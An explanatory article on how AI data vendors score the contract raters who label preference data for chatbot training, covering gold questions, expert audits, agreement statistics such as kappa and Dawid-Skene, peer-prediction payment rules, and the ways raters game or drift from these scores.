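# Gaming and drift in the quality scores of people paid to give feedback for AI training

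## How human feedback work is contracted, scored and used in training

Companies that build AI chatbots pay contract workers, called raters, to judge what their models write. Raters compare answers, grade them, correct them or write better ones, and the AI company trains its model on the results. Most raters never deal with the AI company because they work through a vendor, a firm that recruits and manages raters and sells what they produce. The vendor tracks each rater's accuracy on test questions, agreement with other raters, share of tasks accepted and speed. Any such measure is a quality score. Quality scores help decide who gets paid, who moves up to checking other people's work and who loses access to the work, so raters have a strong reason to care about the score itself.

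The industry developed around reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its further training. OpenAI was an early customer, for its work on GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*, by the vendor Scale AI, says that OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour with a delay of under half an hour, and that Scale was already hiding tasks with known answers among the others.

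### One preference pair, from prompt to reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers written by a model, and a label for the answer a rater preferred. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and the model might write one four-sentence answer suggesting a polite letter and another that fills a page and cites a statute.

Work on the pair begins when an AI company finds that its model is weak at something, in this case legal advice, and pays a vendor to find people who know the subject. The company and vendor then agree on the instructions that raters will follow. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert notes that outsiders almost never see these instructions; the ones OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, an earlier model, are one of the few public examples. He puts a typical contract at around $500,000 over several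 batches, and much of the first batches is thrown away while the two sides work out what they want.

The rater knows very little of this when opening the task, because the project has a codename and the buyer is identified only as "the client". The rater reads both answers and marks a preference on a scale. Some scales have five points with "about the same" in the middle. The one Anthropic used for early versions of Claude had eight points and no middle, which forced a choice. In practice, almost every AI company reduces the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a rater who found one answer slightly better supplies the same data as a rater who found it far better.

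A reviewer, who checks and scores raters' work, may look at the label next and accept it, correct it or send it back. The vendor then delivers the batch to the AI company, which mixes it with the work of many other raters and often with data from other models.

Finally the pair helps to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, meant to be higher for answers people would prefer. The link between rewards and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

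P(a rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. If answer 1 is ahead by one point, the probability is about 73%, and if it is ahead by two, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels that raters gave as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 raters had chosen the page-long answer about the deposit, the best-fitting difference would be about one point in its favour.

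The reward model can then grade any number of answers that no person has read, and further training pushes the chatbot towards the ones with high rewards. Some companies skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimization. Either way, the standard formula has no term for the rater, so a label from someone who spent ten minutes checking the statute counts the same as one from someone who clicked at random.

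### The work in 2026

Such comparisons are now only part of the job. The fullest account of the rest is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an article for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Dzieza writes that training on people's grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were still too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. AI companies therefore set out to buy something like an automatic test for other professions. This is usually a rubric, a written checklist of criteria for grading an answer. A rubric for the tenant's question might require the answer to give the legal deadline for returning a deposit and to cite only statutes that exist.

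One rater writes the rubric, another grades it, a third uses it to grade a model's answers, and a fourth writes the ideal answer, or "golden output". Some projects also have raters write out their reasoning step by step, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Others accept only "stumpers", tasks that a given model fails. A rubric makes grading less subjective, but someone still has to decide what belongs in it, and a rater who faithfully applies a bad rubric produces bad grades.

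In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Brendan Foody (2026), chief executive of Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and wrote of more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid" to train models. That figure presumably counts everyone who has signed up, because the average pay would otherwise be very low. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about two-thirds of revenue going to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's July report on a Mercor financial document. The contractors' share is roughly $410 million, or about $80 each for six months if divided among five million people. Dzieza gives Mercor's own figure of around 30,000 professionals at work in a given week, which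 would put the average at about $13,600. Scale AI's claim of more than 700,000 degree-holders may also count everyone who has signed up.

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath chatbots. Dzieza counts only half a dozen AI companies that buy such data in bulk. When one of them changes its plans, it affects thousands of raters. After the vendor delivers a batch, work stops while the AI company checks how the data affected its model. The project then resumes with new instructions or different people, or does not resume at all. Ruth Fowler, a television writer whose account Longreads (2026) excerpted, was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. With turnover like that, a quality score may be based on a few weeks of work under instructions that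 have since changed.

Pay varies widely. A Wall Street Journal article of January 2026, republished by Mint, reported that dermatologists earn up to $250 an hour at Mercor and poets up to $150. Dzieza describes thousands of people tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour, and then for $16 when the same job came back under a new name. Median pay was $15 an hour among the 160 American data workers surveyed for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. A union that campaigns for these workers helped run the survey, and 160 people can't represent the whole industry, but the result suggests that the advertised rates are not typical.

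### Why quality is hard to observe

A vendor would most like to know how often a rater is paying attention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents this as a number, η (eta), which we can call the effort rate. The rater judges a share η of tasks with care and chooses between the two answers at random, with equal probability, on the rest. If careful people would prefer answer 1 with probability p, this rater picks it with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2.

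When 90% of careful people favour answer 1 in a pair, a fully careful rater picks it 90% of the time, and a rater with an effort rate of 80% picks it 82% of the time. With enough such pairs, a vendor could tell the two raters apart. When careful people split 55 to 45, the figures are 55% and 54%. When they split evenly, the figures are identical, and no amount of checking labels against the majority will distinguish a conscientious rater from someone tossing a coin.

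Close pairs are common because AI companies use preferences mostly where no correct answer exists. Some tenants want the four sentences and some want the statute. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, people labelling the same 300 pairs agreed nearly 80% of the time, which the study presents as better than the usual 60% to 75%. People are also inconsistent in their own choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small and the task unusual (how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user), so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, a vendor that treated every reversal as carelessness would punish many honest people.

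An AI company can't judge an individual rater's work by whether the trained model turned out well or badly. Liu and colleagues call this an attribution problem. They explain that the company pools each rater's labels with everyone else's and with machine-made data, measures the finished model on dozens of different tests, and gets the results long after the work was done.

One partial way round this is to use an influence function, which estimates how much a single training example pushed a model towards or away from good performance on a chosen set of cases. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies the technique to reward models. When people checked 100 labels it had flagged as suspect, they judged 47 of them wrong. The paper concludes from this that biased labels are prevalent in real datasets, which seems too strong, since the method had selected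 those 100 because they looked wrong. A hit rate of nearly half is still useful for finding labels to recheck. However, the analysis covers only the reward model, not the behaviour of the finished chatbot. Lambert describes the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited.

Outside researchers have an even harder time, because public datasets rarely show who gave which label. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares different groups of raters, relies mainly on 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The paper also tried two other well-known datasets but could not use them, because in one, no two people labelled the same item, and the other, HelpSteer2, publishes combined scores with the raters' identities removed.

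### Scores, gaming and drift

Vendors can't observe quality, so they score what they can observe. They publish little about their rules, so the right-hand column below lists common uses rather than any particular vendor's policy.

| Quality score | What it measures | What it commonly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on gold questions | Share of hidden tasks with a known answer on which the rater gives that answer | Entry to a project and the right to stay on it |
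| Agreement rate | Share of tasks on which the rater's label matches another label for the same task | Which labels the vendor keeps, and whose work it inspects |
| Review score | Grade from a reviewer or from an AI judge, a model that checks raters' work | Rework, bonuses, promotion to reviewer |
| Acceptance rate | Share of submitted tasks that meet the project's rules | Payment for the task and access to more |
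| Speed | Time per task against a target | Paid hours, removal from the project |

Each of these is a proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This slightly overstates the problem, because some measures hold up well as targets. How well a given score holds up can only be judged case by case.

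Gaming means raising a score without raising the quality it is supposed to measure. A rater who notices that reviewers like long answers, and so picks the longer one without reading it, is gaming the review score. Gaming does not always make the data worse. Someone who works unpaid minutes off the clock to meet a time target has gamed the speed score but may have done excellent work. Drift is a change over time in what a given score means, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, if a vendor rewrites its instructions, or new reviewers are stricter than the old ones, a score of 90% in June may no longer mean what it did in January.

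Things other than gaming and drift can also lower a score or spoil a label. A rater may make an honest error, such as misreading the statute. Poor preparation makes such errors more likely, and 87% of the workers in the Communications Workers of America survey said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A tired rater may stop reading closely without thinking about the score. A rater may also prefer the short letter, which is legitimate disagreement and what the AI company is paying to learn about. Liu and colleagues cite rates of "preference noise" above 20% in many datasets. They also argue that a preference has no true label, which implies that some of that noise must come from people with different tastes.

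The effort rate doesn't distinguish a tired rater from a shirker, because both are modelled as answering at random on some of their tasks. It also can't describe a rater who always picks the longer answer, since that habit is consistent rather than random, and it trains the reward model to favour length.

Drift and lost effort can also produce the same fall in agreement between raters. Suppose two careful raters label pairs of chatbot answers, and 90% of people would favour the same answer in each pair. The raters will agree on about 82% of the pairs. Then the chatbot improves, its two answers become harder to tell apart, and the split narrows to 70 to 30. The same raters, just as careful, now agree 58% of the time. Agreement would also have fallen to 58% if the pairs had stayed as easy and both raters had begun choosing at random on half their tasks.

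## Hidden test questions and expert audits

A vendor learns more by comparing a rater's answers with a source it trusts than by comparing raters with each other. For a gold question, the trusted source is the known answer. In an expert audit, it is a person who rejudges a sample of the rater's finished tasks.

### How vendors choose and score gold questions

Scale AI needed gold questions quickly for its early OpenAI project because the deadline left no time for a second person to check each label. The tasks were also subjective. For example, a rater might have to choose the most descriptive of four ways to continue a passage. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019), the company gave every task in a small part of each new project to several of its most trusted raters. If nearly all of them chose the same answer, the task became a gold question. Scale let in its wider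 workforce only after it had enough gold questions, which it then mixed in with ordinary tasks that looked the same. At first, every rater got gold questions at a fixed rate. Later, raters whose quality seemed to be slipping got more.

Appen, another vendor, lets its customers write their own gold questions. Its *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 per job, because a rater can see each one only once. It also recommends balancing the correct answers, so that nobody passes by always clicking "yes". According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, customers can use the questions both in an entry quiz and at intervals during the work. The customer sets a minimum accuracy. Appen's *Quality Management* explains that the company removes anyone who falls below it, discards that person's labels and has someone else redo them. Other projects test people mainly at the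 start. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, raters had to rate and rank 100 gold samples before they began real work.

Scoring is harder when the rater writes something instead of choosing from a list. Heeba Khan, an engineer at the health-AI company Qure.ai, had this problem when scoring three people who transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Khan explains in *How Do You Grade the Graders?* that each batch of 30 recordings includes three that doctors or other trusted colleagues have already done. The system counts wrong characters in the transcript, uses a language model to judge whether the translation means the same thing, and gives partial credit for a list of symptoms with one missing.

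Khan puts the industry's usual pass mark at 80% to 90%. This is more lenient than it looks when there are only two answers to choose from. Someone with an effort rate of 60% takes care on 60% of tasks and guesses on the other 40%. If the questions are clear-cut, they get all of the first group right and about half of the second, for a score of about 80%.

### How many tasks an expert has to check

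An audit avoids some of the problems of gold questions. The expert draws the sample after the work is done, so the rater can't tell in advance which tasks will be audited. A random sample also contains hard cases in their usual proportion. But *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that such reviews are expensive and that the expert usually comes from outside the workforce.

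How expensive depends on how much a single audited task reveals. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the effort rate η, derive this from their model:

P(the rater agrees with the expert) = (1 + cη) / 2

The number c measures how clear-cut the tasks are and how far the expert shares the preferences of careful raters. For one pair it equals 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer 1 and pₑ is the probability that the expert does. For an audit, c is the average over its pairs. If careful raters and the expert would all choose the same answer in every pair, c is 1, and the agreement rate runs from 50% for a rater who always guesses to 100% for one who never does. If careful raters split evenly on every pair, c is 0 and the agreement rate is 50% however hard the rater works.

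A rater with effort rate η picks answer 1 with probability ½ + η(p − ½), and the expert picks it with probability pₑ. They agree if both pick answer 1 or both pick answer 2. The probabilities of these two cases add up to ½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), which equals (1 + cη)/2.

Suppose a vendor wants to distinguish a fully careful rater (η = 1) from one who guesses on a fifth of the tasks (η = 0.8), and accepts a 5% chance of failing the careful rater and a 5% chance of passing the guesser. Let c be 0.5, roughly its value when careful people and the expert both split 85 to 15. The careful rater then agrees with the expert on 75% of tasks, and the guesser on 70%.

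An agreement rate measured on n tasks varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the true rate. To hold both errors to 5%, the pass mark has to lie 1.645 standard deviations below 75% and 1.645 above 70%. That requires

n = [1.645 × (√(0.75 × 0.25) + √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.75 − 0.70)]² ≈ 860

audited tasks, with a pass mark of about 72.6%. If c is 0.9, the two agreement rates are 95% and 86%, and about 107 tasks are enough.

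| c | Split among careful people, and for the expert | Agreement if η = 1 | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 0 | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| 0.9 | 97 to 3 | 95% | 86% | 107 |
| 0.5 | 85 to 15 | 75% | 70% | 860 |
| 0.16 | 70 to 30 | 58% | 56.4% | 10,300 |

If the expert spends five minutes on each task, auditing 860 tasks takes about 72 hours per rater. An audit of 30 tasks would be practical, but with c at 0.5 it would misjudge each kind of rater nearly four times in ten.

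Liu and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 audited tasks are needed on three real preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and far fewer on a fourth, Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 860. They are lower limits for the best possible test, which uses the exact share of people who would prefer each answer, so a real audit would need more tasks. They are also based on reducing the two errors to a level Liu and colleagues consider reasonable, not specifically to 5% each. Even a few hundred tasks is too many if a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week and the vendor wants a weekly assessment. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, but would then need someone to check the experts.

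The vendor also has to know c to infer effort from agreement. An agreement rate of 70% fits a rater with an effort rate of 80% when c is 0.5, but it also fits a fully careful rater when c is 0.4. A rater's c can be low just because their taste differs from the expert's. If the expert likes short answers to legal questions and the rater likes thorough ones, the rater will look careless.

Vendors can save money by choosing whom to audit. Scale audited raters whose gold scores lay close to the cut-off, where a wrong decision was most likely. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a privacy dataset, an AI judge screened the explanation for every label, and people reviewed only the raters it flagged often. Liu and colleagues favour giving raters some pairs twice, which requires no expert.

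Gold questions can also reduce the number of checks needed, because a vendor that picks only clear-cut tasks pushes c towards 1. The top row of the table shows the size of this reduction. A rater with an effort rate of 80% has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 such questions in a row right. But requiring a perfect score would be a mistake, because a careful rater who slips on one question in 50 would fail that test 44% of the time.

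### Choosing gold questions with a reward model

Scale used several trusted raters to find each clear-cut task, but a reward model can do this for much less money. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) require that a gold question have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They run the vendor's own unlabelled pairs through a reward model and score the certainty of each prediction from 0 for a 50 to 50 split to 1 for a 100 to 0 split. The pairs with the highest certainty become the gold questions. These should look like ordinary tasks because they come from the same set.

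This works only if the reward model's confident predictions are correct. The team compared its predictions with the existing labels in six public datasets. In most of them, the predictions matched more than 90% of the labels for the tenth of pairs with the highest certainty, and two other reward models gave similar results. The datasets somewhat favored the method. In one of them, UltraFeedback, the labels came from GPT-4, not people. The team also dropped ties from a second dataset and, from a third, pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

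An accuracy a little above 90% could still leave almost one gold answer in ten wrong, so the team's suggestion that human experts review the candidates before anyone uses them seems sensible. The experts should look for patterns as well as individual errors. If a reward model favours long answers, the longer answer will probably win in many of its highest-confidence pairs, and a rater who picks by length will get a good score.

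The team also tested whether realistic gold questions identify careful people better than the attention checks common in surveys. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. For 45 participants, the gold questions were pairs where the reward model's confidence was close to 100%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select. Anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

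The measure of success was how well people did on the other seven pairs:

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of people who passed both | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated the two groups better, as the team expected. But the gaps differ by about four percentage points, which is less than a third of one pair out of seven, and with 45 people in each half of the experiment, that difference could easily be due to chance. The team interprets the larger gap as a sign that realistic questions influenced people's behavior more. It is better evidence that they help distinguish careful people from careless ones, because a test can widen the gap between those who pass and those who fail without making anybody more careful.

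The other seven pairs were also easy. The team chose pairs for which a reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 90%, because it needed a right answer to score against. So people who pass gold questions tend to do well on other clear-cut pairs, but the experiment can't show whether they do well on close ones.

### What a good score can hide

Close pairs can make up most of the work, as they do in PKU-SafeRLHF. The two realistic gold questions in the Prolific experiment came from the same dataset, but a reward model trained on that dataset gave their preferred answers a probability above 99.99%. Questions this easy test whether a rater is paying attention, but reveal much less about the rater's judgement. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), which analysed data from a crowdsourcing platform, found that good workers did significantly better than poor ones on harder tasks but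 differed very little from them on easy tasks. A rater with no legal knowledge can see that a rude or garbled reply to the tenant is the worse one, but may not notice that a polite reply cites a statute that doesn't exist.

Scale AI acknowledged that choosing questions by consensus made its gold set unrepresentative. It accepted this because it wanted to remove malicious and unqualified raters while leaving the others free to express a preference. Such a set seems suitable for deciding which raters to let go, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of two competent raters is better.

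An unrepresentative set of gold questions can also reward a shortcut. When Scale's raters had to choose the most descriptive continuation, the best option was usually also the longest. Raters who picked the longest option without reading stayed above the quality threshold and earned far more than they would have by working honestly. Scale noticed when an audit showed a drop in quality and the average time per task began to fall. It then added gold questions in which the longest option was wrong and gave them extra weight. This was a good fix, but Scale first had to discover the shortcut, which the gold scores had not revealed.

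Raters who recognise a gold question can answer it carefully and put less effort into other tasks. The effort-rate model assumes that η is the same on every task, so it overestimates how much effort these raters put into the rest of their work. Suppose a rater recognises half of the gold questions, always answers those carefully, and has an effort rate of 50% on everything else. On clear-cut pairs, they score 100% on the recognised half and 75% on the rest, or 87.5% overall. A vendor would infer an effort rate of 75%. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that small, reused sets of gold questions are vulnerable to raters who cooperate.

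The obvious remedy is a larger set of gold questions with fewer repeats. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) likewise warns against putting only a handful into a large batch. But every gold question takes time to prepare, and the vendor pays raters to answer it without getting a new label. At Khan's rate of three in 30, gold questions make up a tenth of the work. Raters can also run out of them. If an Appen customer has 100 gold questions and puts one on every page of ten tasks, each rater can do at most 900 ordinary tasks before running out. The customer then has to stop the rater or let the work continue untested.

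A wrong gold answer harms careful raters most because they reliably give the right answer. If 5% of the gold answers in an otherwise clear-cut set are wrong, a fully careful rater scores 95% and a rater with an effort rate of 80% scores 86%. These scores are the same as those for c = 0.9, so the 5% error rate raises the number of gold questions needed from 29 to about 107.

Disputable answers are probably more common than that, even in carefully made data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people without AI tools relabelled a set of pairs that other people had already verified, and they matched the original labels only 76% to 81% of the time. Not all of those mismatches are errors in the original labels, but a vendor that drew its gold questions from such a set without filtering would see careful people score about 80%, the same as someone with an effort rate of 60% would get on a flawless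 set.

Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that people who fail the entry quiz get no pay for it and can never work on that job. Raters can contest a question, though, and Appen automatically pauses a job if too many people miss and contest its gold questions. A customer can also accept more than one answer, such as both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for the mood of a tweet. This doesn't work for a preference pair, because every rater would pass a question that accepts both answers.

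Appen and Khan treat old scores differently when a gold answer changes. On Appen's platform, a correction updates the scores of everyone who answered the question, and under the newer guide, people who failed because of that question can return. Khan's system freezes the gold answer when the rater receives the task, so a doctor's later edit can't change a score already given. It also never applies a higher pass mark to past work. Freezing makes scores predictable, but it preserves any mistake in the original answer. Appen's approach seems fairer when the original gold answer was wrong.

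### Showing raters the right answer

Vendors can also use gold questions to teach raters. With visible gold, the rater learns right after answering that the task was a test and sees the correct answer. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers drew boxes around every face in photographs that contained between one and 14 faces. Each box was scored by its overlap with the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two covered, and a missed face scored zero.

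Regular visible gold raised the average score from 73.7 to 75.5. A more elaborate version raised it to 79.3. This version showed workers their running accuracy and quality tier, retested those who did badly, and could block them after three failures in a row. No other method the team tried beat the baseline, including paying more for photographs with more faces. There was no significant difference between giving a bonus to workers who did well on the tests and warning those who did badly.

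Some of the improvement may have come from careless workers leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody had learned anything. Many workers left after a few tasks once they came across the tests, which the team considers a good sign. A vendor may not mind whether its workers improved or the careless ones left, but it would need to recruit more people if workers left.

Quality declined over time when workers were tested only at the start, but held steady when they were tested regularly. Regular tests took up 20% of the first 100 tasks. A schedule with frequent tests at first and fewer later took up 11% and kept quality just as steady. For hidden test questions, Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A rater who labels 1,000 pairs would therefore get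 about 32, close to the 29 in the table above.

Showing workers the expected answers to test questions lets them report any that are wrong, but it also makes the tests easier to recognise and pass on. Appen lets customers hide the answers for this reason, though workers then can't learn from them.

The larger problem for chatbot training is that many preferences have no correct answer, unlike the outline of a face in a photograph. Feedback can safely teach a rater to check whether a statute exists. But if it also tells raters that the short letter to the landlord was the right choice, they will learn to give the vendor's preference instead of their own, and their scores will rise as a result.

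## Scores based on agreement with other raters or with oneself

A vendor with no trusted answer to check against can compare different raters' labels for the same task. This is cheap if several people label it anyway, and nobody has to decide the correct label in advance. The vendor can also give one rater the same task twice and compare the two labels.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict, can be high even when the raters know little. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for made-up statutes. One passes 80 answers and the other passes 70. They both pass 65 and both fail 15, so they agree on 80%. If each had given the same number of passes at random, they would have agreed on about 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

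Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Here 75% of the pooled labels are passes, which makes chance agreement 62.5% and alpha also about 0.47. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which is useful when each person sees different tasks.

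Both numbers depend on the mix of tasks as well as on the raters. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), warn that accurate raters can get a low kappa when one label is much more common than the other. Take two raters who are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If half of the answers cite a made-up statute, their kappa is 0.64. If only one answer in 20 does, it is 0.25, although they agree on 82% of answers in both cases. (Passonneau and Carpenter's own example gives a kappa below zero, but it uses the raters' accuracy of 90% as if it were their agreement rate.)

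The correction for chance is simpler for preference pairs. If the vendor shuffles which answer comes first, "answer 1" should win about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one. Two careful raters who agree on 58% of close pairs have a kappa of 0.16, which would fall below most cut-offs. Passonneau and Carpenter call such cut-offs "rather arbitrary". They also point out that two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing, and that when two raters disagree, none of these statistics shows which one is right.

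### Estimating the raters and the answers together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to find out which rater is right. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors question the same patient and nobody knows the true answers. The labelling vendor Toloka includes the method in its software library, *crowdkit*. It usually works like this:

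1. Take the majority label on each task as a provisional true label.
2. For each rater, work out how often they gave each label when the provisional truth was "real statute" and when it was "made up".
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each label is on each task, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

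Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of step 3. Label 1 is correct for 20% of items and label 2 for the rest. On one item, two raters choose label 1 and the third chooses label 2. Based on the raters' error rates, the probabilities of these three responses are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1 if label 1 is correct, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 if label 2 is. Multiplying each label's three probabilities by its frequency gives 0.00975 for label 1 and 0.0768 for label 2. Dividing 0.0768 by the sum of the two results gives label 2 a probability of 89%, even though most of the raters chose label 1.

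So the method can accept a lone dissenter's label over the majority's, but only if the majority's mistakes are scattered. Suppose three raters check 100 answers, of which 80 cite real statutes, 10 cite obvious fakes and 10 cite convincing fakes. Two of the raters never look anything up, so they both pass the convincing fakes. The third looks up every statute and gets all 100 right. The majority vote labels the convincing fakes as real. In step 2, the two careless raters therefore get a perfect record, and the careful one appears to wrongly reject 10 of 90 real statutes. Step 3 makes the majority's labels on those ten answers look even more certain, and nothing changes after that. The careless raters finish with an estimated accuracy of 100% and the careful one with 90%, although the true figures are 90% and 100% respectively.

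More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the method assumes that raters make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. Two people who independently missed half of the fakes would sometimes miss different ones. These two always miss the same ones, so the explanation that fits the data best is that the statutes are real. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls the method's use of peer agreement "a popularity contest for labels", which is a little harsh given the lone dissenter above but fits the convincing fakes well.

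Dawid-Skene beats a simple vote when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre raters, and the method recovered 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more of the correct labels than majority voting. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) found that it can also pick out a few experts among many spammers, where voting does badly. But it did worse than voting when there were two types of item, because it gave most of the weight to people who were experts in only one. A project that mixes legal and medical questions could easily have this problem.

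A vendor can turn the result into a quality score. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the conventional method, which averages the rater's probability of giving the right label over the possible labels. "Right" has a clear meaning for statutes, but for a preference pair the method has to assume that one answer is truly better. A rater who reliably prefers short letters therefore looks like one who makes many errors.

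### Guessing the majority

Suppose 70% of people prefer the longer answer in every pair. Two honest raters then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A rater who always reports the longer answer agrees with honest raters 70% of the time. If everyone does this, agreement rises to 100% and the data no longer include the preferences of the other 30%.

| Behaviour of the two raters | Agreement | Kappa |
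|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 58% | 0.16 |
| One reports honestly, the other always picks the longer answer | 70% | 0.40 |
| Both always pick the longer answer | 100% | 1 |

Scoring by agreement penalizes honest raters whose preferences are in the minority. A rater who honestly prefers long answers agrees with honest colleagues 70% of the time, while one who prefers short answers agrees with them only 30% of the time and could raise that to 70% by reporting the opposite preference. If pay or access to work depends on the agreement rate, raters in the minority have a strong reason to do this. Guessing what others will choose is also faster for everyone, since a glance shows which answer is longer.

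Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve this. Kappa would detect two raters who always click on answer 1, because their chance agreement would also be 100%. But if the answers are in random order, raters who always choose the longer one click on each position about equally often, so their chance agreement is about 50% and they get a perfect kappa.

### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to reward honesty when nobody knows the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. Their rule pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's, with payments set so that honesty earns the most if everyone else is honest. This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Everyone giving the same answer every time may also be an equilibrium, and it can pay better.

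Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a rule under which blind agreement earns nothing. They were thinking of jobs such as spotting offensive images or grading coursework. For each task, the payment is proportional to

(1 if the two raters agree, 0 if they don't) − (agreement expected from their labels on other tasks)

If both raters label every image "fine", they always agree, but their other labels would lead one to expect this, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who toss coins also earn zero on average. If half of the images are offensive and both raters look carefully and are right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of images, compared with an expected 50%, and earn an average of 0.32 per image.

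Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. If there is any chance that a trusted rater also labels each task, this equilibrium is essentially the only one. The proof assumes that each task has a true answer, that raters who try are right more often than not, that raters who make no effort can do no better than a coin flip, and that raters don't know whose labels the vendor will compare with theirs.

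The last assumption fails if raters judge by length. In the example with the 70 to 30 split, honest raters agree 58% of the time against an expected 50%, so they earn 0.08 per pair. If they all pick the longer answer instead, they always agree and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, about six times as much for almost no work.

Copying a chatbot creates the same problem, because raters who consult similar chatbots will agree with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the vendor also label the tasks with a chatbot and make the comparison separately for each label the chatbot gave. Among the pairs where the chatbot chose answer 1, raters who copied it will all have chosen answer 1, so they agree as often on different pairs as on the same pair and earn nothing. Honest raters still agree more on the same pair than on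 different ones, as long as they notice something that the chatbot's label doesn't capture.

The team tested the idea on two datasets of subjective labels with five chatbots, simulating cheaters who copied the chatbot or guessed on some of their tasks. People's labels shared information that the chatbot's labels did not contain, provided the vendor used the same model as the cheaters. The team doubts that the method can catch people who form their own judgement and then adjust it, at least without a lot of checking against known answers.

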